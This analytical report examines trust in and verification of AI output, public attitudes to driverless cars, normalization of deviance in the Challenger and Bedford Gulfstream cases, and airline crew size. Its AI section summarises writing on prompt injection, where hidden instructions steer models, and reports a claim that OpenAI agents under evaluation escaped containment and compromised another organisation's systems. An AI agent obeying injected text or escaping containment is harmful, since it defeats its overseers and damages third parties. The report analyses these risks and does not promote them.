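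Some of the change may come from the questionnaire. Stack Overflow says that a neutral option added in 2025 redistributed students' answers about trust, and some people who chose it might otherwise have chosen "somewhat trust". But a neutral option should also draw people away from distrust, so it would not explain why unfavourable views of AI more than tripled among all respondents, though a change in who received the question might.

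The gap is less puzzling if people use AI because it is useful and its mistakes are easy to find. Nearly half of developers surveyed in 2026 said their trust depended on whether the output was easy to verify. As the tools save more time, these developers can use them for more work every year without accepting answers unchecked. But this protects them from mistakes only if they actually check.

### What people say they check and what they do

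All the evidence on trust above is self-reported, and so is much of the evidence on checking, including the most direct study of how the two relate. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say this (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

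The result depends on a few respondents. When Pyae removed five who had given the same answer to all ten questions, the correlation became −0.12, so trusting users may check slightly less. Because the survey happened only once, it cannot show whether the same people checked more when they were new to chatbots. People do seem to choose what to check, since about 68% said they always verify facts, compared with 52% for numbers and 37% for creative ideas.

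Some people check AI output far less than they claim to, and others are willing to skip checks after brief use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that some participants who claimed to verify a model's output completely had accepted its summaries uncritically. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people tried a system that drafts reviews of research literature and requires human approval at several steps. After one short session, 22 of them (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

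Stack Overflow's surveys provide rare evidence on how checking changes over time. In 2026, 16% of respondents said they were visiting the site more often to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than in 2025. Developers may be checking less, or they may now be checking somewhere else.

Test results can show whether users miss errors. Hümmer and colleagues gave participants four mathematical problems, which they could solve with ChatGPT's help. Only 47.8% answered the most complex one correctly, and participants' belief in the answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The companion paper on the third wave reports a gap of up to 80.8 points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Either figure would mean that many people failed to catch wrong answers, but not that they had become worse at catching them over the six months.

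A chatbot's usage logs don't show whether a user copied an answer straight into a report or spent an hour checking it first. Follow-up questions are ambiguous, since people ask them both to test an answer and to get more text. Here too, researchers would need to plant errors or collect months of records of what people do outside the chatbot. De Jong notes that most studies of how people rely on AI advice cover a single session.

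One experiment suggests that users can become more sceptical of a chatbot and still accept about as much of what it writes. This is a reason not to use trust ratings as a substitute for observing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows which evidence supports each claim in a chatbot's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but there was no significant difference in how much they relied on its answers. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate change, and learning an unfamiliar interface may have left them less time to edit.

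## How public attitudes move as a technology spreads

Chatbot users know the product they are judging, but surveys of the general public often ask about machines that most respondents have never used. In February 2026, only 5% of American adults said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

Repeated surveys only partly support the common expectation that people fear a new technology at first and accept it once it becomes familiar. Americans became more worried about AI as its use spread, and their fear of driverless cars has gone up and down for a decade. In San Francisco, where people see robotaxis (driverless taxis) every day, support rose quickly.

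### Ten years of fear of driverless cars

AAA, the American federation of motor clubs, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars every year since 2016. The table shows the share who said they would be afraid to ride in one.

| 2016 | Early 2017 | Late 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78% | 63% | 73% | 71% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

Whether Americans have become less afraid of driverless cars depends on the starting year. The share of U.S. drivers who fear them fell by 14 percentage points, from 75% in Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) to 61% in My Central Oregon's *AAA*. But it has fallen by only 2 points since late 2017, and has risen by 6 since 2022.

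Some of the smaller changes between surveys are probably noise. AAA's 2019 survey had 1,008 respondents (Insurance Journal, 2019). With samples of that size, a difference between two years has a margin of error of at least 4 points. That may be why AAA called its early 2017 figure of 78% unchanged from the year before (Fortune, 2017).

The larger swings in fear of self-driving cars are too big to be sampling error. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports a 10-point rise within months, and Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports a 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* notes that AAA linked the high level of fear in 2019 to well-publicised accidents. Fear would not jump like this if people just grew a little more used to the idea each year.

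The share of drivers who are afraid also leaves out those who are undecided. In 2024, 66% of drivers were afraid, 25% were unsure, and the remaining 9% trusted the cars. A year later, 26% were unsure and 13% trusted them. Although trust had risen slightly, AAA Western and Central New York's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13% of drivers in 2025 thought carmakers should prioritize developing self-driving vehicles, down from 18% in 2022.

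### Attitudes to AI and to driverless cars compared

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, with almost all of the rise coming in the first months after the release of ChatGPT. The share was 50% in 2025, even though ChatGPT use had kept growing.

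In March 2025, 26% of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025). The figure was 25% when YouGov repeated the question that September. By May 2026, it had risen to 32%, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026). In San Francisco, support for autonomous vehicles rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025).

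The market research firm J.D. Power found that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, but confidence in automated vehicles did not change (Pavlov, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*). Understanding the technology evidently isn't enough to make people want it.

| Measure | First | Middle | Latest | People per survey | Points per year |
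|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA: afraid to ride in a self-driving car | 75% (2016) | 71% (2019) | 61% (2025) | About 1,000 | −1.6 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (2023) | 50% (2025) | 5,000–11,000 | +3.6 |
| YouGov: enthusiastic about driverless cars | 26% (March 2025) | 25% (September 2025) | 32% (May 2026) | 1,100–1,200 | +5.5 |
| GrowSF: support autonomous vehicles in San Francisco | 44% (2023) | – | 67% (2025) | About 800 | +12.5 |
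| J.D. Power: can define full automation | 43% (2024) | – | 58% (2026) | About 2,900 | +7.5 |

The yearly rates are hard to compare because the series cover different periods. AAA's rate is an average over nine years that included several reversals. YouGov's covers only 13 months, and its 6-point rise has a margin of error of about 5 points. Projecting YouGov's rate forward from this single poll would have most Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars by 2030.

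Other surveys of attitudes to AI and robots mostly show growing caution. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel analysed three rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, with about 80,000 respondents, and found that Europeans became more wary of robots between 2012 and 2017, especially at work. A study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm, compared answers from 17 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT. It found that people were using AI more, but trusted it less and worried about it more. In Britain, worry about AI was still rising in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

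### More trust in assistance, less in driverless cars

A single question about "self-driving cars" combines technologies that people may judge differently. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) separates them. Each year, the foundation showed about 2,000 drivers a video explaining six levels of automation, using the same definitions throughout, and then surveyed them. Level 2 is partial automation, a Level 4 car drives itself under some conditions, and a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere.

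Between 2019 and 2025, drivers' trust in Level 2 automation rose, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. They also became less comfortable with the idea of Level 5 taxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with the idea of Level 5 trains. These trends were all statistically significant. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that Level 2 technology might malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5.

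Familiarity could explain this pattern. Most newer cars offer partial automation, so many drivers had a chance to try it during those years, while few had ridden in a driverless car. The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal turns may have harmed the reputation of higher levels of automation. However, the survey does not track how people's own experience affects their attitudes, and it covers only licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about vehicle automation.

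The survey also contains a small panel study, because 316 drivers happened to answer in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. The foundation reports how many people moved from each level to every other level, so readers can work out the totals.

| Preferred level | 2019–20 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
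| 0 or 1 (little or no automation) | 20% | 22% |
| 2 (partial automation) | 24% | 32% |
| 3 (car drives, driver takes over when asked) | 22% | 21% |
| 4 or 5 (driverless) | 34% | 25% |

Over about five years, 111 people came to prefer a lower level of automation, 74 came to prefer a higher one and 131 did not change. Fifty-four people gave up a preference for a driverless car and only 27 acquired one, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times. If people answered partly at random, some would still drift towards the middle, because those who started at Level 5 could only move down and those at Level 0 could only move up. But random changes would roughly cancel out, leaving the totals about the same.

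Changes in who answers the survey each year therefore do not fully explain the falling interest in driverless cars. These 316 drivers may not represent the country, though, and the survey measured which level of automation they preferred, not which they would accept. Someone might have chosen Level 4 in 2019, when it was an attractive idea, then bought a car with good lane centring and decided it was enough.

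### Are riders comfortable because they have ridden?

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them. In the Pew survey that Bishop describes, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report a similar gap from a survey of 8,567 Americans in February and March 2026. About 72% of riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden. (Their figures are higher than Pew's partly because they include people who were "somewhat comfortable".)

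People who already like the idea of self-driving cars are more likely to take a first ride, which researchers call self-selection. A survey taken once therefore cannot show how much of the difference in attitudes between riders and non-riders existed before the first ride and how much resulted from it.

Self-selection could fully explain why riders are more comfortable with driverless cars only if comfortable people were roughly eight times as likely as others to try one. Out of 1,000 Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 70 had ridden in a driverless car, and about 50 of those riders were comfortable with the cars. Among the other 930, about 195 were comfortable. If the rides changed nobody's mind, then about 50 of the 245 comfortable people (20%) had chosen to ride, compared with 20 of the 755 others (2.6%).

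That difference is large but not absurd. In the same survey, adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with some college education. Willingness to get into the car might make as much difference as age and education. The true effect of a ride is probably between zero and the full 51-point gap.

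Even if every new rider experienced the full 51-point effect, doubling the share of Americans who have ridden from 7% to 14% would raise the share of all adults who feel comfortable by only 3.6 points (0.07 × 51). For some time, most people's opinions will continue to depend on what they see and hear rather than on riding.

The same problem affects AAA's finding that drivers whose cars have assistance features are 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars. People who distrust such features may avoid buying them or switch them off, though Insurance Journal describes familiarity as the apparent key to easing anxiety. The field trials in borrowed cars are better evidence of familiarity's effect.

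A panel study could properly measure how a ride affects attitudes if it began before a robotaxi service opened. Denver's had not yet opened in August 2026, when Axios' *Poll* (2026) found that 58% of voters who hadn't ridden in an autonomous taxi said they were unlikely to and 32% said they were likely to. Researchers could ask the same people again a year later and compare how much the attitudes of riders and non-riders had changed. If 65% of the eventual riders had been comfortable beforehand and 72% were afterwards, the estimated effect of riding would be about 7 points, minus any change among non-riders.

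Even that comparison would have a weakness, since people may ride because they have just become more comfortable. Giving free rides to a random half of the volunteers would solve this. It still would not measure the effect on people who refuse to volunteer, whose opinions matter most for whether the whole public accepts the technology.

### Cities with and without robotaxis

Comparing cities avoids part of the problem, because residents see robotaxis whether or not they choose to ride in them. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that Americans are more likely to accept autonomous vehicles if they live where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates, while most people elsewhere remain sceptical. In 2024, J.D. Power found that confidence in the technology was 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, compared with 20% among non-riders in the general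 population.

Those 14 points may overstate the effect of seeing the cars, because companies choose where to start and may prefer cities whose residents and politicians welcome new technology. They could also understate it, because the most enthusiastic residents of those cities had already ridden, leaving a group of non-riders more sceptical than the city as a whole.

When a poll follows one city over time, fixed differences between cities can't explain a change in opinion. GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, found in *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) that opposition to autonomous vehicles in the city fell from 51% to 29% between September 2023 and July 2025. The group suggests that residents became more comfortable as they saw the cars regularly. Supporters' most common reason, given by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human drivers.

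National opinion also improved during those years, though less. In AAA's survey, the share of respondents afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2025, while opposition in San Francisco fell by 22. If the national change shows what would have happened in San Francisco without robotaxis, about two-thirds of the local shift came from local causes. This estimate is rough because being afraid to ride in the cars differs from opposing them. GrowSF also supports autonomous vehicles. Its first poll followed several incidents involving Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, so some of the later rise in support may be a recovery from an unusually low point.

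Los Angeles also has robotaxis, but people there doubt their safety. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe or very safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport. The share for taxis and ride-hailing cars with a driver was 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

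Residents were more positive about personal safety. About 23% considered autonomous vehicles safe from harassment or crime, while 17% said the same of ride-hailing with a driver. Women accounted for almost all of this difference, with 21% feeling safe from harassment in an autonomous vehicle compared with 13% with a human driver. A woman who thinks a robotaxi is slightly more likely to crash might still choose it to avoid being alone with a stranger, so rising use in Los Angeles would not necessarily mean that people had come to trust the driving.

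San Francisco's 67% is the share of people who supported allowing robotaxis, while Los Angeles's 9% is the share who rated them as safe. People can do one without the other. Los Angeles residents may also have had less exposure to robotaxis. Only 5% had used an autonomous ride-hailing service in the past year, while 28% had used one with a driver. In a county that large, many residents may seldom see a robotaxi even if hundreds operate there.

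### When opinion worsens and willingness grows

People's opinion of a product and their willingness to use it can move in opposite directions. In 2026, Americans' general impression of Waymo fell while their willingness to consider using it rose, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*.

Different people may have become more willing to ride in a robotaxi and more critical of Waymo. The company was expanding into new cities, so more people could realistically consider taking a ride. People elsewhere still knew Waymo mainly from the news and may have come to think less of it. One person could also change in both ways. She might dislike what robotaxis will do to taxi drivers' jobs but still order one when it arrives sooner than the alternative.

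The British public's greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). A record of safe trips would not relieve this fear, which might even grow as the technology improves.

People also use AI in general despite worrying about it. Half of Britons use it every week, and their concerns about privacy and trust do not seem to stop them, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Yearly surveys of software developers suggest that they, too, increased their use of AI while trusting it less. Forecasts of how widely people will use a system should therefore not rely on whether they say they like it.

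Polls can also underestimate future use by asking people to assume that price and convenience stay equal. When YouGov asked 1,002 Americans to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver on those terms, 78% preferred the human driver, as did 85% in its British poll. The polls didn't measure how many would still prefer a human driver if the driverless taxi cost a third less. More than half in each country (53% in the US and 59% in Britain) said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, but few of them had ever had to make the choice.

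### Differences between countries

Exposure to driverless cars does not seem to determine a country's attitude toward them. Robotaxis have operated in the United States for years and now serve more than ten major cities, yet Americans were mostly uncomfortable with driverless cars in a November 2026 YouGov poll of eight countries. So were people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Singapore was the exception, with 43% positive, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026).

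This is weaker evidence against an effect of familiarity than it seems, because a country can have robotaxis in ten cities while most of its people have no experience of them. The poll does suggest that attitudes differ between countries for reasons other than exposure. In 2021, before most places had robotaxis, 27% of people worldwide said they would feel safe in a driverless car, and no country had more than 45%, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*.

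YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that Britons were the most wary of the eight publics, with 73% uneasy. An earlier YouGov poll also found 73% of Britons uncomfortable, but it asked about being a passenger, while AutoSpies describes the 2026 figure as discomfort with allowing the cars on British roads. The matching figures therefore don't show that attitudes stayed the same.

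The 2026 poll is more useful as a baseline. London licensed robotaxis only in August 2026, so most respondents had little chance to try one. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to believe that these would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Repeating the questions in London and in British cities without robotaxis would be a good test of whether seeing the cars changes people's minds.

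### Familiarity and awareness of harms

According to the familiarity account, people fear what they don't know, and uneventful contact with a technology reduces that fear. This account fits the rise in support in San Francisco, the growing trust in partial automation and perhaps the growing comfort with driverless trains. It also fits the Bayesian model of how individuals learn to trust a machine.

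The rival account is that people know little about a new technology's risks at first and worry more as they learn about them. This fits the jump in concern about AI in 2023, the declining trust in Levels 4 and 5, and the growing wariness of robots at work in Europe. Concern about AI also stayed high as more people used chatbots, which is hard to explain if familiarity alone reduces worry.

The two accounts conflict less if people learn different things from their own experience than from other people's. Passengers mostly experience trips on which nothing goes wrong, while people who only follow the news hear about crashes and incidents involving school buses, because safe trips aren't reported. Both kinds of information increase as a technology spreads. If so, opinion should improve where people use or see the technology often, and may worsen elsewhere.

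General AI is harder to fit into this explanation, because many people use chatbots themselves. But a question about AI's growing role in daily life covers much more than chatbots. People may like a chatbot's recipes and still worry about their jobs, their children's education or the power of the companies that build AI, and using the chatbot gives them little evidence about any of those. Attitudes also do not all move from fear to acceptance. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey found that, between 2021 and 2023, Americans became more concerned about the welfare of AI systems and also felt more threatened by them.

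People may also object to a technology mainly when they bear the risk. In J.D. Power's 2026 confidence index, the highest-scoring item was comfort with self-driving commercial vehicles transporting goods. Yet J.D. Power reports that only 16% of consumers were comfortable sharing the road with fully automated heavy trucks. A forecast based on the first question would be much more favourable than one based on the second.

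### Whether experience reduces the demand for human control

People who accept automation may want just as much human oversight. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of an autonomous vehicle if something went wrong, and as many thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport as those who had not, but they were just as likely to want manual control and community input.

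This is striking because riders should be less concerned about control. Enthusiasts are more likely to ride, and uneventful rides should reassure them further. One explanation is that people see manual control as insurance that they never expect to use but lose nothing by wanting. Riders had also accepted trips in cars without anyone at the wheel, so they insisted on less control in practice than in their answers.

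The repeated survey question closest to measuring demand for control is the AAA Foundation's, which asks drivers how much a lack of control over driving concerns them. Between 2019 and 2025, that concern declined for partial automation, where drivers are still supposed to be in control, as did every other concern about partial automation. Most concerns about higher levels of automation showed no significant trend.

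Other polls suggest that people accept automation more readily if somebody remains responsible for it. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a member of staff on board. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that operate them. A government that relaxes its rules because driverless cars have become popular could therefore misread what its voters have accepted.

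## How skipped checks become normal inside organisations

People can stop doing a required check even though nobody has changed the rule or wants less safety. Repetition dulls each person's attention, but groups also relax their standards because colleagues learn from one another what counts as normal. Diane Vaughan, Scott Snook and Jens Rasmussen have each explained how a group's standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them.

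### Three explanations

Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

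Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance. Challenger's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Several earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, which the design had not predicted. University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* describes how NASA redefined the damage as an acceptable risk each time. Reviewers then compared new damage with the damage they had accepted before, not with the original design. Each step was small, so nobody noticed how far the standard had moved.

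In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage caused so little alarm. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They thought the most unusual damage was unlikely to happen again, and they came to see frequent damage as normal performance. Senior managers and safety staff relied on the same engineers for information, so further reviews tended to confirm the first judgement.

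Snook, a US Army officer, studied an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. His book *Friendly Fire* attributes the accident to practical drift, which its publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* outlines four stages. Planners write rules for groups that depend closely on one another. At first people follow these rules even when the groups work mostly apart. Later, each group adapts the rules to its own tasks. Then the groups come to depend on one another again, and their separate habits clash. Nothing needs to go wrong before that point, so there may be no warning sign such as a damaged seal.

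Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push people away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and people move away from unacceptable workload by saving effort. Both movements tend to bring them closer to unsafe performance. This is hard to see when several defences guard against the same accident, because dropping one has no visible effect and each department may not know which defences the others have already dropped.

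The three accounts imply different speeds:

| Account | What sets the pace | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | How often something goes wrong without a disaster | Records show the accepted limit widening after each such event |
| Practical drift | How long groups work without needing the full procedure | The written rule stays the same, but isolated groups depart from it in different ways |
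| Migration towards the boundary | How strong the pressure from cost and workload is | People drop checks faster after budget cuts or staff shortages, and slower when pressure eases |

None of them gives a rate, such as the share of checks a group will drop in a year. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the drift Rasmussen described. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how fast real organisations drift.

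The accounts also overlap. Vaughan includes pressure from schedules and budgets, and Ladkin (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, points out that Snook's book relies heavily on Rasmussen's idea. Many accidents will therefore fit all three. The best test would be to study an organisation where mishaps and workload rise and fall at different times, and see whether skipped checks track mishaps or workload.

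### The crash at Bedford

On May 31, 2014, two pilots tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, in a Gulfstream G-IV business jet with its gust lock on. The lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, prevented the pilots from raising the nose. The jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

After starting the engines, pilots of this jet are supposed to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they will go in each direction. This flight-control check would have revealed the lock. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined data from a recorder on the jet, which covered 176 takeoffs over nine months, including the last one, all by the same two pilots. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), they did a complete check before two of these takeoffs and a partial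 check before 16.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists which takeoffs these were. Dividing them into four equal groups shows how the habit changed:

| Takeoffs | Complete or partial checks | Share of takeoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–44 | 11 | 25% |
| 45–88 | 2 | 5% |
| 89–132 | 3 | 7% |
| 133–176 | 2 | 5% |

Most of the decline came early. The pilots did some kind of check before eight of the first 14 takeoffs, including both complete checks, but before only about one in 16 after that.

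At the average pace of flying, the 14th takeoff would have been around September 20, 2013. The pilots completed their yearly refresher courses, which included simulator training, on September 17 and 20. If the estimated takeoff date is right, the checks became rarer just after the training, when one might have expected them to become more common.

The recorder probably captured only the end of a longer decline. A pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier recalled a complete check before every flight. By the time the recording began, the crew was already leaving the rudder out of most of its checks.

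The NTSB thinks the Bedford pilots probably decided at some point to skip the check, and that skipping it then became their accepted practice. It suggests that people who repeat a check for years without finding anything come to see it as less important. Large airlines often pair pilots who have never met, which makes private habits harder to keep up. The Bedford pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, so their habits could change together. One of them was the chief pilot, whose job included making sure crews followed procedures. The company had passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not observe a flight.

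Normalization of deviance fits this case poorly, because the controls had worked on all 175 earlier takeoffs and the pilots had no mishap to explain away. Practical drift fits better, because a small, isolated group stopped following a rule that had not changed. The pilots were probably under little work pressure, as they had flown only 8.9 hours in the previous 30 days, but Rasmussen's account also covers people who just want to save effort.

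The case closely fits his point about hidden defences. With the gust lock on, a mechanism was supposed to stop the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees. When investigators tested nine other jets of the same model, the levers moved three to four times that far. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the design from drawings, without a test of whether it worked. As long as pilots remembered to release the lock, neither the missing checks nor the faulty mechanism had any visible effect.

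The pilots' experience did not justify skipping the check. From 175 takeoffs without locked controls, they could conclude only that the problem was unlikely to occur on more than about 1.7% of takeoffs, by the rule of three. Even if the controls had been unlocked on all of the jet's roughly 2,745 flights since 2000, a rate of one in 900 would still be plausible, which is far too high for a mistake that can kill everyone on board.

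### How often other crews skipped the check

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common the omission was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015.

| Check before takeoff | Bedford crew | Industry sample |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 82% |
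| Partial | 9% | 16% |
| None | 90% | 2% |

The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford pilots might not be unusual. In this sample, leaving out part of the check was common, but skipping it as consistently as those pilots did must have been rare.

The industry figures may be too favourable, however. They come from the roughly 1% of business aircraft operators that monitored their flight data, and pilots who know that somebody reviews the recordings are probably more careful. The figures also don't show whether the 2% comes from a few crews who never checked or from many who occasionally forgot.

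The crash had a limited effect on other pilots. The share of flights without any check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% afterwards, but had risen back to 2.03% by the end of 2015. The share with only a partial check did not change significantly. In the three months after the NTSB published its final report, crews failed to complete the check on 17.58% of flights, almost the same as the 17.66% before.

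### Applying the idea to AI

Since 2025, several writers have used Vaughan's term for how companies build and use AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies it to growing over-reliance on language model output, especially in agents. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Rehberger argues that companies let models act on untrusted text, see that it usually goes well, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025) shared the essay under the same title and wondered whether anyone would care before such an attack caused serious economic harm. These writers rely on argument and analogy rather than measurements.

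In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with NASA before Challenger, the nuclear industry before the Three Mile Island accident and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They argue that AI companies likewise face pressure to move fast, treat past success as proof of safety, keep information from reaching the people who need it and lack independent oversight. As evidence, they cite safety researchers who resigned publicly and companies that write and enforce their own safety policies. But they accept that the same facts would fit organisations learning under difficult conditions, and they describe their contribution as conceptual.

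Deviance is also harder to identify in AI than in a space shuttle. O-ring damage violated a design specification, whereas AI has few mature standards, so whatever companies commonly do becomes the standard. A company that lets an agent act unsupervised from the first day has not drifted from any standard or earlier practice, even if what it does is dangerous.

Claude Code is closer to practical drift, because it had a set procedure and users moved away from it by approving nearly every prompt. But Anthropic then deliberately and publicly changed the procedure itself, a step that none of the three accounts covers in much detail.

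Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could go beyond analogy. Researchers would collect successive versions of AI companies' safety policies and compare the changes with outside events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive. Dates alone may not distinguish the two, because a rival's new model can be both a competitive threat and a source of information about risk. Researchers would also need to examine companies' stated reasons and whether the evidence supports them.

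Incident reviews could provide a closer parallel to the O-rings. According to Barkett and colleagues, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment in July 2026 and compromised another organisation's live systems. If reviewers of a later escape found it acceptable because it was less serious than this one, even though the original rule was that no agent should get out, that would be normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense.

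### The organisations that investigators never see

Investigators usually start with a disaster and work backwards. They rarely examine organisations that skipped the same checks without an accident, or that rightly dropped a useless check. Rasmussen observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following every rule exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule.

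In observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, cited by the NTSB, crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49% of flights. If these departures had no effect on safety, investigators would still find one in about half of all accidents, so finding one does not by itself show that it contributed to the accident.

The NTSB reports industry data showing that crews who don't follow procedure are substantially more likely to make errors later in the flight. This is better evidence of danger because it does not depend on a crash. But careless crews may both skip steps and make more errors, so the skipped steps may not be causing the errors. Crews also go on to land after 97% of unstable approaches, against most airlines' policies. Either nearly all crews have drifted into taking too much risk, or the policies are stricter than they need to be.

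Reviews that combine many cases don't necessarily show whether the normalization of deviance causes incidents. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), cited by Barkett and colleagues, examined 33 studies and found signs of it in every industry they covered. The University of Aberdeen describes a related project that uses real incidents to validate the resulting framework. But if the normalization of deviance is common everywhere, it will turn up in most incidents whether or not it caused them.

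NBAA's approach avoids much of this bias because it counts checks on ordinary flights. However, it measured only whether pilots completed the check, not how often the check revealed a fault, so the risk added by the 25,381 incomplete or missing checks is unknown.

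## How aircraft, trains and lifts came to run with fewer operators

Crews usually drop a check quietly, but removing a person from the cockpit takes a public decision. Americans argued for about half a century over how many people an airliner's cockpit needs. The dispute is unusually well documented and shows how long a human role can last after the technology to replace it exists.

### Autopilots arrived and crews grew

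The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot near Paris in 1914, flying past the spectators with his hands off the controls. In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. The autopilot turned pilots into supervisors for much of each flight, but neither invention removed a pilot from the cockpit, and pilots still land most flights by hand.

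Airline crews grew even as autopilots spread. The chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) begins in 1931, when US rules required a copilot only on larger airliners and most passenger aircraft flew with one pilot. Two-person crews became the norm from 1933. In 1935, Pan American added a flight engineer to the crews of its flying boats to look after the engines and other systems.

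After a series of accidents to four-engined aircraft, President Truman ordered an inquiry in 1947. Airlines argued that flight engineers were no longer needed on domestic routes, since mechanics on the ground could do the repairs. Pilots and engineers replied that traffic, radio calls and complex aircraft were tiring out two-person crews. In 1948, regulators sided with the unions and required an engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

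That rule depended on an aircraft's weight. In April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced it with criteria based on the crew's workload, and certified the twin-engined DC-9 jet for a crew of two. The Boeing 737 followed in 1967.

### One aircraft, two sizes of crew

Permission to fly with two people did not settle the matter. Pilots' unions wanted a third person in the 737, and the outcome differed between airlines:

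| Airline | People in the 737 cockpit | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| United | Three from 1970 | Arbitration after a long trial |
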